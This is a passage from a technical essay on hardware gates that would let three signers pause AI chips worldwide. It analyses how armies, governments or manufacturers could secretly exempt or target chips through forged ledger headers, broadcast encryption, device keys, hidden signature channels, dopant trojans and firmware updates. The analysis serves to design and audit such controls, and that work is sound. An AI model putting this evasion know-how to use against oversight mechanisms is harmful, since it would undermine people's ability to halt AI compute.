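3. A committee of 512 randomly chosen validators signs the header. Their signatures combine into one, with a list of who took part. The gate adds up the public keys of those members and checks the combined signature once. It needs signatures from at least two-thirds of the committee, or 342 members.
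4. The signed header leads, through a path of six hashes, to an older header that the validators have finalized, which means that they could not reverse it without heavy losses. The gate relies on this older header.
5. Another path of hashes connects the finalized header to the authorization message, much as a path connects a chip's nonce to a signed tree.
6. The gate learns the public keys of the next committee, which the signed header also fixes through a path of five hashes.

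Someone, presumably the factory, has to give the gate a trusted block to start from. From there, the gate can only move through the committees in order, without skipping any.

These are still the main parameters in *EIP-8390* (Lion, 2026), a draft proposal from August. Lion counts 901,505 validators and puts each committee's term at about 27.3 hours. The data service beaconcha.in gives the same committee size and term in its documentation, *Sync committee for a period*. A gate that checks in once a week would therefore have to process six or seven committee changes. At 48 bytes a key, each new committee's keys take up about 25 kilobytes, so the gate would read roughly 150 kilobytes of keys a week.

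A zero-knowledge proof would reduce this. The owner's ordinary computer would run all the checks and produce a short mathematical proof that they had succeeded, and the gate would verify only that proof. The proof is useful here because it is small. Its ability to hide the underlying data, which gives it its name, isn't needed because the data is public. Lion reports that verifying a similar proof, which covers every validator instead of a committee, takes milliseconds and requires no keys. The verifier needs only a fingerprint of the program that performed the checks.

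### A private copy of the ledger

The army controls everything that reaches its chips, so it could show them a private version of Ethereum, with the authorization message in a block that nobody else had seen. To do this, it would need 342 signatures from the committee that its chips currently accept.

The army would need them only once. Kissling (2024), in *EIP-7657*, warns that a dishonest committee majority of this size can make light clients accept a false header and may take over later committees. The false header would name a new committee whose keys the army had made, so it could then sign as many private blocks as it liked.

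The committee members would lose nothing for signing falsely. Ethereum confiscates part of a validator's deposit for some kinds of cheating, which is known as slashing, but Lion confirms that it has no such penalty for false committee signatures. Kissling proposed one in 2024, and the proposal is now marked as stagnant. Even if Ethereum adopted it, a whole committee of 512 validators could lose at most its own deposits, about 24,000 ETH at the average deposit in August 2026.

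Succinct's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Sync Committee* defends the committees on the grounds that a random draw is very unlikely to produce a dishonest one. Succinct's own light client accepts a false header only if fewer than 52 of the 512 members are honest, and its developers put the chance of drawing such a committee at about 1.7 × 10^-34. Under the ordinary two-thirds rule, which is less strict, 342 dishonest members would be enough. If half of all validators were dishonest, the chance that a random committee contained that many would be roughly one in a hundred trillion.

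That argument is convincing against an attacker who has to wait for a lucky draw. But a government could approach the members after the draw, since the ledger shows who they are. Large staking companies run many validators each, so the government might not have to persuade 342 separate people. Succinct also argues that anyone who controlled more than two-thirds of all deposits would have more profitable attacks, but an army that wants to keep its chips running isn't looking for a profit. A false header shown only to the army's own chips would also leave no public trace. Snowfork, which builds bridges between blockchains, concludes that the committee protocol may not be adequate on its own for bridges.

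One optional rule in the specification would make forgery far easier. If a light client makes no progress for about 27 hours, it may accept the best update it has received, even one with a single committee signature. The rule keeps clients from getting stuck when too few members sign. An army could withhold real updates from its chips, give them one signed by a single corrupt member, and wait out the 27 hours, or skip the wait if it also controlled the clock. The gate would have to omit this rule, but then every covered chip in the world could stop if updates went too long without 342 signatures.

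Lion proposes abolishing the committees and having light clients check proofs that cover all validators. One powerful graphics processor can produce such a proof in about six and a half minutes. A forger would then need signatures from validators with two-thirds of all deposits. If they signed two conflicting histories, Ethereum could confiscate a third of all deposits, or about 14 million ETH.

The plotters are penalized only if somebody finds and reports the conflicting votes. The army would show its chips only the short proof, which could hide the votes, so the plotters might keep their deposits if none of them revealed the votes. A leak seems likely because validators holding two-thirds of the deposits would be involved, but the risk of a leak is a weaker deterrent than an automatic fine.

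Bitcoin relies on computational puzzles instead of a committee. Its participants compete to solve them, and the solutions serve as evidence that a block is genuine. Choudhuri and colleagues required six consecutive blocks as proof of publication. They estimated that forging one block in July 2017 would have cost about $28,000 in lost earnings, which comes to about $168,000 for six. An army could easily afford that. Anyone with enough time could also forge the six blocks, so the researchers suggest using a trusted clock to reject blocks produced too slowly. A forger would then need most of the Bitcoin network's computing power.

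If each gate revealed the hash of the last block it accepted, inspectors could catch an army that used a private ledger. They would look for that hash on the public ledger, and it would be missing if the chip had followed a private version. They would not need the chip's serial number. This would work only where the army let inspectors in, but it would fit the random checks that Buterin has in mind.

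### A chip that has been switched off

A chip that comes out of storage has a record only of the committee that was in place when its owner switched it off. To catch up after a year, it would have to process about 320 committee changes and eight megabytes of keys. This is manageable, but the chip cannot check whether the history it receives is the one everyone else saw.

An attacker could exploit this by collecting old keys. Committee members from a year ago may have left Ethereum and withdrawn their deposits, so they would risk nothing by selling their keys. With 342 keys, the attacker could write a false year of history starting on the day the chip went into storage.

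In notes on using light clients to start up Ethereum software, Adrian Sutton writes that the safety assumption holds for only about a day in practice, because the committees change daily. Weekly authorization messages would leave gaps seven times as long. An owner could give the chip new headers every day, but an owner who wanted to deceive it would withhold them.

People who use a light client can restart from a recent block supplied by a source they trust, but a chip would need somebody else to provide that block. The factory or a repair centre could give different owners different blocks. The three signers could include a recent block in each weekly message, but the gate would then depend on them to identify the public ledger. They are also the people most able to issue a secret permission, so a block from them is poor evidence that they haven't done so.

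### Posting something that others cannot use

The signers could also post to the real ledger without revealing the full message. They might post only its hash and give the army the message, or post an encrypted copy and give the army the key. Or they might post the words "epoch 412: run" in plain text but keep the three signatures private. In each case the ledger would have an entry, but no other owner could use it to run a chip.

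Choudhuri and colleagues found a similar flaw in their first attempt. If everyone knew the release token in advance, a cheater could obtain the encrypted result and quit before the others received it. The cheater alone could then post the token and decrypt the result. The researchers solved this by building the token from random numbers that each party keeps secret until all of them have the encrypted result.

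The solution is simpler for authorization messages, because they contain nothing secret. The gate should accept only an entry that contains the exact text and all three signatures, unencrypted. It should also require the entry to be in one agreed place on the ledger. Otherwise, the signers could hide the message among millions of other transactions and tell only the army where to look.

If the gate relies on a zero-knowledge proof, auditors must check that the program producing the proof enforces these rules. A badly designed program might accept an encrypted entry together with a hidden key. The gate would then receive a valid proof, but nobody reading the ledger would find a usable message.

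### When the ledger changes its rules

Ethereum changes too often for a check fixed in silicon. The data that committee members sign depends on a version number that changes with each upgrade, so a gate built to accept only today's version would reject every signature made after the next upgrade. Upgrades also change where data is found. Ethereum's *Electra Light Client* changes the positions of the finalized header and the committees in the hash tree, and *Gloas Light Client* changes the path to the record of transactions.

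The committees may not last as long as a chip. Ethereum introduced them in October 2021, according to eth2book's *Part 4*. Lion proposed removing them less than five years later and acknowledges that this would break every light client built on the present protocol. The proposal is a draft without a date, and it leaves open who would produce the replacement proofs, since Ethereum would not pay anyone to do it. Data-centre owners would have a reason to pay for the proofs, because their chips would stop without them.

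Ethereum also plans to replace its signature method. In *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025), Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, gives 2029 as his target for making the whole system secure against quantum computers. He wants to finish well before 2032, when he thinks there is at least a 1% chance, and probably more than 10%, that a quantum computer could break current signatures. The first switch would be ready in late 2031 at the soonest, based on the earlier estimates for on-chip controls. If both schedules held, a switch built for today's Ethereum signatures would be out of date before anyone could use it.

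Chips that went into storage before the change would also be vulnerable to anyone with a quantum computer, who could calculate old committee members' private keys from their public keys and forge the missing history without bribing anyone.

An outdated rule would stop all chips alike, but whoever provided the correction could choose which chips received it. The manufacturer would have that choice if it installed new rules through firmware. The three signers could instead publish the new rule on the old ledger before the upgrade, in the same form for every chip. Everyone could then see if the signers were replacing Ethereum with a ledger they controlled. But a chip that was switched off during the changeover would still need the old rule to read the announcement, and the old committee keys might no longer be safe.

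### A signature service and a witnessed log

The nearest thing to a working global authorization message is drand, a public service that produces random numbers and is run by a group called the League of Entropy. According to future-drand, a software library that uses the service, the group includes Cloudflare and the Ethereum Foundation, and drand's quicknet network publishes a new value every three seconds. *Drand Quicknet Verification* describes the operators as "semi-trusted" and well known.

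Each drand operator holds a share of a secret key. In every round, at least a set number of operators must use their shares to produce one signature on the round number, and everyone receives the same signature. In the older version of the service, they sign the round number together with the previous signature. Cloudflare's *Randomness generation* explains that a smaller group can neither predict nor influence the result. On the first networks, a signature is 96 bytes and the public key that verifies it is 48 bytes.

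Apart from the three-second rounds, this is very close to "epoch 412: run". But a drand signature does not prove publication. Enough operators acting together could sign future rounds in secret, just as Buterin's three signers could. Including the previous signature in each message would not prevent this, because they could sign the rounds in order. The older network produces a signature every 30 seconds, so a year of rounds needs about a million signatures, which a computer could easily produce.

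The drand service would be more useful for dating the signers' messages. The signers would include drand's latest value in each authorization message, and the gate would check it. The signers could then no longer prepare a year's worth of messages in advance without help from the drand operators, although they could still sign a new one for the army each week. The ledger could check the value too. In drand's *Verifying the quicknet beacons on Ethereum* (2025), a developer reports adding support for this check after an upgrade made the calculation efficient.

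Drand's history shows the risk of building a single service's key into hardware. When drand (2023) announced quicknet, it was already closing an earlier network, fastnet, and expected to shut it down completely within about six months. A gate that accepted only fastnet's key would have permanently stopped working once that network shut down.

A public log would prove publication more simply than a blockchain. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest Certificate Transparency, the logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Someone could put the authorization message inside a certificate request to Let's Encrypt, a free service that submits all its certificates to a public log. The log's operator adds each entry to a hash tree and signs the top hash. The gate would check that signature and the path of hashes linking the message to the top hash. In a log used only for these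 messages, five years of weekly entries would total 260, and a path would need at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes.

The log's operator could show the army a different list from the one the public sees. Independent organisations called witnesses reduce this risk by signing each new top hash after checking that the operator has only added entries to the log since the last one. If the gate requires signatures from seven of nine witnesses, an operator would need at least five witnesses to sign both of two conflicting lists for each list to get seven signatures.

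A pause would leave a gap in this protection. If the public log stopped at week 412, a secret list that added a message for week 413 would not conflict with it. Witnesses who checked only that the list had grown correctly could sign it in good faith. To close the gap, witnesses would also have to publish every top hash they signed, along with the new entries. Adding a dated entry to the log every day, even during a pause, would help too, because a secret list would soon conflict with the public one. Ethereum already does this, because it keeps adding blocks whether or not the AI chips are running.

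| Evidence the gate requires | What it adds | Who could help the signers make a secret exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Three signatures only | Nothing | They need no help |
| A drand value in the message | Prevents signing far in advance | They need no help if they sign a new message each week |
| Entry in a witnessed log | Others can copy the message | The log's operator and seven of nine witnesses, in the example |
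| Entry on Ethereum, checked through a committee | Others can copy the message | 342 members of one committee, or one member if the gate allows the 27-hour rule |
| Entry on Ethereum, checked through all validators | Others can copy the message, and forgers risk their deposits | Validators with two-thirds of all deposits |
| Entry on Bitcoin | Others can copy the message, and forgery costs money | Anyone with enough computing power |

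For a chip with fixed circuits, a dedicated log looks more practical than Ethereum. Its founders could promise to keep the format unchanged for as long as the chips last, which Ethereum's developers will not do. The drawback is that plotters would have to corrupt far fewer people, and governments could identify and pressure those people individually. A gate could require entries in both a log and Ethereum, so that plotters would have to deceive two separate groups. But then a failure of either would stop every covered chip, and any one of three signers can already halt the scheme.

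## Whether keys and serial numbers inside the chip allow targeting

Any owner can copy a published authorization message, but a chip can't use it without the key to read it. Pay television similarly sends the same signal to every household with a dish, but only subscribers' decoders can turn it into pictures. If the gates in AI chips held secret keys like these, the signers could post the same weekly message for the whole world on a public ledger and still exclude one country's chips.

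### One message that some chips cannot use

Cryptographers call the technique broadcast encryption. Suppose a gate runs only if it can obtain the week key, a random number that the signers choose each week. The signers encrypt a copy of the week key for each of several groups of chips and publish all the encrypted copies in one message. A chip outside all the groups receives the message but can't extract the week key. Grouping the chips makes the message shorter, because encrypting a separate copy for each chip would require ten million copies for ten million chips.

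*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002) describes a much shorter way, the subset-difference method, first presented in 2001. The method arranges the receivers, here the chips, as the leaves of a tree that splits in two at every level. With eight chips, the tree splits into chips 1–4 and 5–8, then into pairs, then into single chips. Every group is one branch minus a smaller branch inside it, such as chips 1–4 minus chip 3.

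The factory first gives the whole tree a random number as its label. A one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, turns the label of any branch into three numbers: a label for its left half, a label for its right half and a key. Anyone who knows the label for chips 5–8 can therefore calculate the labels for every pair and every chip in that half, but can't calculate the label for the whole tree.

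Chip 3 receives the labels for chips 5–8, chips 1–2 and chip 4. From these it can calculate every label in the tree except the labels of the branches it belongs to: chip 3, chips 3–4, chips 1–4 and the whole tree. To exclude chip 3, the signers encrypt the week key with the key made from chip 3's own label. Every chip except chip 3 can calculate that key.

The factory repeats this for each smaller branch, using a new random label each time, so that the signers can also address groups such as chips 1–4 minus chip 3. Chip 3 gets two more labels for the branch of chips 1–4, one for the pair 3–4, and one key for weeks when the signers exclude nobody. Including its earlier labels, chip 3 now holds seven secret numbers, from which it can calculate the keys of all 17 groups it belongs to.

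| Chips the signers want to exclude | Groups that get an encrypted copy | Copies in the message |
|---|---|---|
| None | All eight chips | 1 |
| Chip 3 | All except 3 | 1 |
| Chips 3 and 6 | 1, 2, 4 and 5, 7, 8 | 2 |
| Chips 1 and 3 | 5–8, then 2, then 4 | 3 |
| Chips 5–8, which belong to country Y | 1–4 | 1 |
| All except chips 5 and 6, which belong to an army | 5 and 6 | 1 |

Excluding a country whose chips fill one branch takes no more space than excluding a single chip. Naor and colleagues suggest this use, with all the players made by one manufacturer as their example. The last row shows that exempting one army during a pause takes just as little space.

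The method also works for millions of chips. With 2^24 (about 16.8 million) chips, each chip stores ½ × 24² + ½ × 24 + 1 = 301 secret numbers. At 16 bytes each, they take up less than 5 kilobytes, and the chip can calculate about 67 million keys from them. To exclude r scattered chips, the signers need at most 2r − 1 encrypted copies. Naor and colleagues needed about 1.25r in simulations with randomly chosen receivers. Excluding a thousand stolen chips would therefore add at most 1,999 copies, or 32 kilobytes, to the message. Excluding a country with 2.1 million chips, an eighth of the total, would take one 16-byte copy if its chips filled a branch.

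Giving chips random positions in the tree would not protect the country. If the signers had a list of the country's 2.1 million chips, they would need at most 4.2 million copies. Those would make a 67-megabyte file, which a data centre could download in seconds.

The film industry already uses this method. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification for copy protection on Blu-ray discs, gives each player a set of secret device keys and a 31-bit number, enough for more than two billion positions in the tree. The disc carries a block of encrypted copies, and a player that can use none of them "shall conclude that it is revoked". According to the specification, each revocation takes an average of 1.28 encryptions, and a key higher in the tree revokes a contiguous range of players at once.

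Players must also check a signature on that block. The signature proves who issued the block, but not that every player can use it. The same would be true of Buterin's three signatures. Two chips with the same message and history would behave differently because they held different secret numbers, so a gate that uses broadcast encryption fails the identity-blind test.

### Public keys, batch keys and shared secrets

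A gate that only checks signatures needs the signers' public keys but no secret. Those keys can be the same in every chip. If the gate uses nothing that differs from chip to chip, it passes the test.

Petrie wires the public keys permanently into the circuit using mask ROM, a type of memory whose contents are set by the manufacturing masks. Petrie avoids burning the keys into antifuses after manufacture because someone could set them wrongly, by accident or on purpose. Mask ROM also favors equal treatment because every chip made with the same masks contains the same keys, whereas with antifuses a factory could burn a different key into each customer's chips.

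Petrie also advises using different authorization keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can unlock only one batch. The signers would then issue a separate signature for each batch and could withhold one. The chips in a batch can easily all be meant for one country. Nvidia, for example, designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, and withholding the signature for a batch of chips like that would in effect target China.

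Buterin's scheme also protects against theft because a thief would need the private keys of all three signers. The designers could give every chip the same list of, say, five public keys for each signer. If someone stole a private key, the signers would move all chips to the next key on the list. But a chip in storage would miss the change and keep accepting messages signed with the stolen key. Later models would need the same list too. Otherwise, the signers could stop one generation of chips while another ran.

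Targeting can be most precise when the signers share a secret with each chip, as in Petrie's two backup designs. One design stores a 256-bit key in each security block. The other needs no cryptography. Each block holds 10,000 random bits, its nonce selects 50 of them, and the authorizer has to send back their values. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know up to half the bits and would have to guess the other 25 of the 50 in each new request, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

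If all chips held the same secret, the gates would treat them alike. But anyone who took one chip apart and read the secret could forge permission for all the others, which is why Petrie advises making stored secrets unique. All chips can safely share a public key, because an attacker who reads it cannot use it to forge permission.

Petrie would also put several different kinds of block into each chip, so that one weakness cannot defeat them all. But if the chip cannot work unless every kind of block does, a single kind with its own secrets is enough to make the whole chip fail the test.

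### The device keys in today's AI chips

Current data-centre chips hold individual keys. They use them for remote attestation, signing reports that let a distant customer check a chip's software before sending it confidential data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security analysis, describes Nvidia's system. Nvidia fuses a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU, and a chain of five certificates connects the chip to Nvidia's root certificate. The chip also combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, whose certificate is signed with the device key.

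More than one chip model has these keys. Intel (2026) lists both the H100 and the newer B200 among the chips that its attestation service supports. NVIDIA also installs a key in its switch trays, which carry traffic between chips. The company has separate certificate authorities for its manufacturing facilities, so a certificate could show where it made a part.

A device key is harmless if the gate cannot read it and nobody needs an attestation report to obtain or use the weekly message. The gate then makes the same decision whatever key the chip holds. Owners could still use attestation to reassure their customers, and inspectors could use it to count chips.

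Either condition could fail if governments wanted the same hardware to do more. O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to check a chip's location. Servers in known places send the chip challenges, it signs its answers with a private key that no other chip has, and the delays show roughly how far away it is. They suggest that regulators could deactivate chips found in countries under export controls, or that a chip could work out its own location and restrict itself. A gate used in either arrangement would no longer be identity-blind.

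Attestation could also put pressure on an owner without involving the gate. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a chip in Nvidia's confidential mode releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has been verified. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the possible results of a check, has fields for the status of the certificates behind the reference firmware and the reason for any revocation. If Nvidia similarly revoked the device certificates of one country's chips, those chips could still do ordinary work, but customers who insisted on confidential computing would go elsewhere.

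Chips could still be told apart if the keys were removed. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguished individual GPUs by small differences in timing, and uses such differences to identify a chip without any key from the manufacturer. A chip without a serial number could therefore still have a gate that identifies it, so an auditor has to check what the gate is connected to.

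| What the chip holds | Identity-blind test | What the signers could single out |
|---|---|---|
| The same public keys in every chip | Passes if the gate uses nothing else | Nothing |
| A different public key for each batch | Fails | Any batch, including one made for a single country |
| A secret shared with the signers | Fails | Any chip |
| Broadcast-encryption keys | Fails | Any chip or branch of the tree |
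| A device key that the gate cannot read and the weekly message does not require | Passes | Nothing through the gate |
| A device key that a chip must use to get permission | Fails | Any chip |

### Hidden triggers in the weekly message

A dishonest manufacturer could build a gate that follows the published design until a secret signal arrives, then blocks chips with certain serial numbers. The weekly message would be a convenient way to send the signal because every chip has to read it.

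Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common signature method in which the signer picks a new random number for each signature. One message therefore has an enormous number of valid signatures, and the signer can choose among them. A corrupt signer could keep making signatures until one gave the desired result in a secret calculation that the doctored gates also perform. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described hidden channels of this general kind in 1983.

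If the result has to contain a 24-bit marker meaning "this is an order" and an 8-bit country code, the signer would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which would take 72 minutes at a million signatures a second. If an honest signer produced one signature a week, the marker would appear by accident about once in 17 million weeks. The public and the other two signers would see an ordinary valid signature.

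The small number of hidden bits limits how much information the signal can carry. Naor and colleagues point out that any message that excludes a set of receivers must contain enough information to identify the set, because anyone could work it out by testing which receivers can decrypt the message. Identifying 1,000 arbitrary chips among 2^24 takes about 15,500 bits. At 32 hidden bits a week, one signer would need more than nine years to send the list. Choosing one of 256 countries takes only eight bits, but each chip must already contain something that identifies its country. Hidden signals are therefore most useful against groups that the factory has marked in advance.

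Fixing the wording of the authorization removes the easiest places to hide targeting information. The gate should accept "epoch 412: run" in exactly that form and reject any extra space, field or record. AACS LA, by contrast, requires disc players to skip record types they do not recognise. That lets the format grow, but in an AI chip the same rule would leave room for a list that only doctored gates could read.

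Some of the additions discussed earlier would also give the signers choices, which they could use to hide a signal in the message. If the message had to contain the hash of a recent Ethereum block, they could choose among the week's 50,400 blocks and so convey more than 15 bits. A rule could prevent this by specifying one block, such as the first after midnight on Monday. The top hash of a nonce tree, included to keep out old messages, is harder to constrain, because whoever builds the tree can add junk entries until the hash contains the bits they want.

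BLS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, allow only one valid signature for each message and key, so the signer can't choose among several. The signer converts the message into a point on a mathematical curve and multiplies that point by the private key, without using a random number. Drand and Ethereum's committees both use this method. Three BLS signatures on the same message can be added together into one, which also has only one valid value. The gate would still have to reject alternative ways of writing the same value.

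A circuit that checks BLS signatures would be larger or slower than the 9,000-gate ECDSA circuit in Petrie's design, although speed hardly matters for a weekly check. The more serious drawback is that a quantum computer could break BLS, and the main post-quantum replacements allow many valid signatures for one message, as ECDSA does.

A hash chain, which Leslie Lamport proposed for passwords in 1981, would avoid both problems. The signer hashes a secret number 500 times, and the manufacturer builds the last result into every chip. In the first week the signer publishes the 499th result, which the gate hashes once and compares with the 500th. The next week the signer publishes the 498th, and so on. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second value that fits a given week, and quantum computers give little help in reversing a good hash function. But the signer can't tie a value to a recent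 block, and anyone who has the value for week 463 can calculate the values for all earlier weeks. The signer could therefore give an army a year's permission in a single 32-byte number, so the gate would still need proof of publication.

Owners could add a filter, a small computer between the network and the gate that lets through only the expected bytes. Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz developed the theory of such devices, which they called reverse firewalls, in 2015. With BLS, the filter can confirm that it is passing on the only valid signature, but with ECDSA it can't reliably remove a hidden signal. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, and anyone can change the second to one other valid value, but the first stays the same and could carry the signal. The filter could also deliver every message at the same hour, so that arrival times would convey no information.

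A filter at the gate does not cover the chip's other inputs, so a signal could be hidden in a software library or in a file that the chip processes. Some triggers need no signal, such as a doctored gate that stops one batch of chips when its counter reaches epoch 600. An inspector would have to find that circuit before then.

### Comparing chips with each other

Inspectors can look for chips that differ from the rest by examining a random sample. If 1% of chips are different, the probability that a sample of n chips contains none of them is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. An inspector who examines 299 random chips therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one different chip, whether the total is one million or ten million. If the examination recognises a different chip only nine times out of ten, the inspector needs a sample of 332 to have the same chance of finding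 one.

Smaller deviations are much more expensive to find. If an army held 10,000 altered chips out of ten million, or one in a thousand, inspectors would need a sample of 2,995. Taking a chip apart to photograph its circuits destroys it, so at an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, the smaller sample would cost about $9 million and the larger one about $90 million, before any laboratory work.

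These figures assume that every chip is equally likely to be selected. An army with a secret exemption would have good reason to keep its chips out of the sample, and inspectors could then examine every other chip without finding an altered one. Inspectors could instead sample chips at the factory, before the chips are assigned to customers, but this would miss later changes, such as burning a fuse.

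A supplier can treat customers differently for decades, as the Swiss company Crypto AG did. It sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation, reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. Friendly governments could get secure machines, while others got rigged ones whose messages the two agencies could read. The CIA stayed involved until 2018. A technician with one machine from each group could in principle have found the difference by comparing them.

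Comparing images of two chips would not have exposed a hidden setting in Intel's PC hardware, because the option was part of the ordinary product and the images would have matched even if only one chip had it turned on. Intel builds in a small separate computer, the Management Engine, which runs its own software. In 2017 Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, of the security firm Positive Technologies, studied Intel's configuration files and found an undocumented bit that disables most of the Management Engine once the machine has started. The bit's name referred to High Assurance Platform, a US government security programme. Intel confirmed that it had made the change at the request of equipment manufacturers whose customers were evaluating that programme.

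Every AI chip could contain the same circuit for recognising serial numbers. All 299 chips in the sample would then look identical, and each could contain the means to stop one country's chips. Inspectors would have to read the design to find such a circuit, and then confirm that the finished chips follow it.

### Reading the design and checking the silicon

A single gate, such as one of Petrie's 40,000-transistor security blocks, is small enough for people to study in full. Software that traces how information flows through a circuit could also test whether any signal from the serial number, the device key or the factory's fuses can affect the decision to run, which is close to a direct check of the identity-blind condition. Petrie suggests making several different physical layouts of the block to hinder attackers, but inspectors would then have to check every layout.

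Ansari compares these scattered blocks with FlexHEG, which puts all the controls in one "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Its designers recommend starting from open-source security chips such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, whose designs anyone can read. But Ansari notes that the processor would monitor every instruction and all data entering or leaving the AI chip. A hidden signal could therefore reach it in any file, so auditors would have to rule out far more than they would for a gate that reads one short message.

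The rest of the chip is a much larger problem. A circuit that stops the chip could be outside the gate, anywhere among an H100's 80 billion transistors. Petrie points out that modern chips contain many blocks designed by other companies, which makes it easy to add the security blocks but also means that no single firm's plans describe the whole chip. Inspectors would need access to some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets to establish that nothing outside the gate can shut the chip down, and some of those inspectors would presumably work for rival governments.

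Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well inspectors can compare finished chips with their plans. One team made 40 small changes to the plans of four finished chips, so that the plans no longer matched the silicon. The other team ground the chips down, took thousands of electron-microscope images and used software to look for differences. It found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one in the chips made with 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre processes. The three it missed were in the 28-nanometre chip, which had the finest features.

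The search also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small building blocks of digital circuits. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms for people to check. AI chips use finer manufacturing processes than any chip in the study, so a search of them may also miss things, as this one did at 28 nanometres. However, inspectors could limit the closest examination to the gate and the wires around it.

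Some changes leave the visible layout untouched. Manufacturers add tiny amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) showed that changing the dopants in existing transistors could hold part of a circuit at a constant value without altering its wires. In one example, this weakened a random number generator based on Intel's design so that an attacker had to guess 32 bits instead of 128, and the generator's output still passed the standard tests. A factory might use the same technique to disable the gate in one customer's chips.

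Becker and colleagues expected such changes to escape even detailed optical inspection. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) reported that the changes are visible with an electron microscope, because differently doped areas appear lighter or darker under the beam. The inspector has to remove the upper layers and examine the contacts to the transistors, which takes more work than photographing the wires. This may be practical for a gate that occupies a small part of the chip, but it would still destroy every chip in the sample.

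## Whether firmware updates allow targeting

Inspectors can verify only what a gate does when they examine it. If part of the gate runs as firmware, anyone who can replace that firmware can later change which chips the gate lets run, and the silicon will look the same.

### Who controls the gate's code

In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware file, and the chip trusts the file because the manufacturer has signed it. A gate built this way for Buterin's scheme would also keep the three signers' public keys in the firmware file. The manufacturer could sign a version that contains three other keys, or no gate at all, and give it to one customer. The manufacturer would then have more power than the signers, because it could exempt chips without getting a signature from any of them.

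Rollback protection restrains owners but not the manufacturer. The chip stores the lowest firmware version number it may run, in a counter that can only increase, and refuses any older file. Petrie advises owners to raise this number when they first install the licensing firmware, since they could otherwise go back to a version without licensing. Every signed release at or above the stored number will still run, so if one contains a serious mistake, an owner can exploit it indefinitely by never raising the number past that release.

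Petrie's stronger hardware design takes this power away from the manufacturer by fixing the keys in the circuit during production, so nobody can change them afterwards. Someone who stole the private keys could authorize chips for as long as the chips lasted, and destroying every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and storing the keys in special hardware, which makes theft and loss less likely but can't remedy either.

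### An update that works on one device

Apple already authorizes updates for individual devices. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, before a device installs an update, it sends Apple's server its ECID (an identifier unique to its processor), a nonce, and a fingerprint of each part of the new software. If Apple still permits that version, the server adds the ECID to the fingerprints and signs the result. When the device starts up, it checks that the signature matches both the software and its ECID.

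Apple authorizes software installations separately for each device to keep people from installing old versions with known security holes. It can stop signing such a version, and nobody can reuse an earlier authorization from another device. But a company that authorizes each device separately could also refuse to authorize a particular device, or sign special software for it.

A court tried to use this ability in 2016. On 16 February, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The order, published online by the U.S. Department of Justice, suggested that Apple provide a signed software file that would run from the phone's temporary memory and add no delay between passcode attempts. The file would contain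 the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped its request in March after finding another way in.

Tying the file to one phone was meant to protect everyone else's phones. If AI chips had the same feature, a court or government could order the manufacturer to exempt or stop one owner's chips without the three signers taking part or even knowing.

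### A signed release that removed a limit

A manufacturer can also release an exemption by accident. In February 2021, Nvidia introduced the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, with a limiter that halved its speed at mining Ethereum's cryptocurrency, to leave more cards for gamers. Smith (2021) reported a month later in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that Nvidia had given developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiter. Nvidia withdrew the driver, saying it contained code meant for internal development.

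The withdrawal came too late, because anyone with a copy of the driver could keep using it. The cards accepted it because Nvidia's signature on it was genuine, and it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked.

Petrie expects a licensing gate to be simpler than this limiter, since the gate doesn't have to recognise what kind of work a chip is doing. But a simpler gate would not prevent the same mistake. Engineers who test a chip need versions without the restriction, and anyone who obtains such a version with a valid signature is exempt. If one army had the only copy, it could run its chips while all the others stopped, whereas a leak to everyone would make a pause fail for everyone.

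### Leaving the gate out of updates

The simplest protection is to allow no updates. The manufacturer could then not exempt or block anyone after production, whether by choice, by mistake or under a court order, but any error in the gate would last as long as the chip. That risk is smaller for a gate that reads one short message than for most software. However, the rest of an AI chip needs regular corrections, and owners would be unlikely to accept a chip that couldn't receive them.

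A compromise is to fix the gate in silicon and let the manufacturer update the firmware in the rest of the chip. If the gate contains logic that the chip can't work without, as in Petrie's hardware design, new firmware elsewhere can't make that logic run without a valid message. The manufacturer can therefore no longer exempt an army from a pause with a firmware update.

Firmware outside the gate can still stop chips selectively. The firmware that manages the power supply could read each chip's serial number and switch off the chips in country Y. The controller that carries the weekly message to the gate could discard the message in one firm's chips. The gate would pass the identity-blind test in both cases. To rule this out, the scheme would need safeguards on all firmware that can halt the chip, which on a modern AI chip is much more code than the gate contains.

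### Requiring the signers to approve updates

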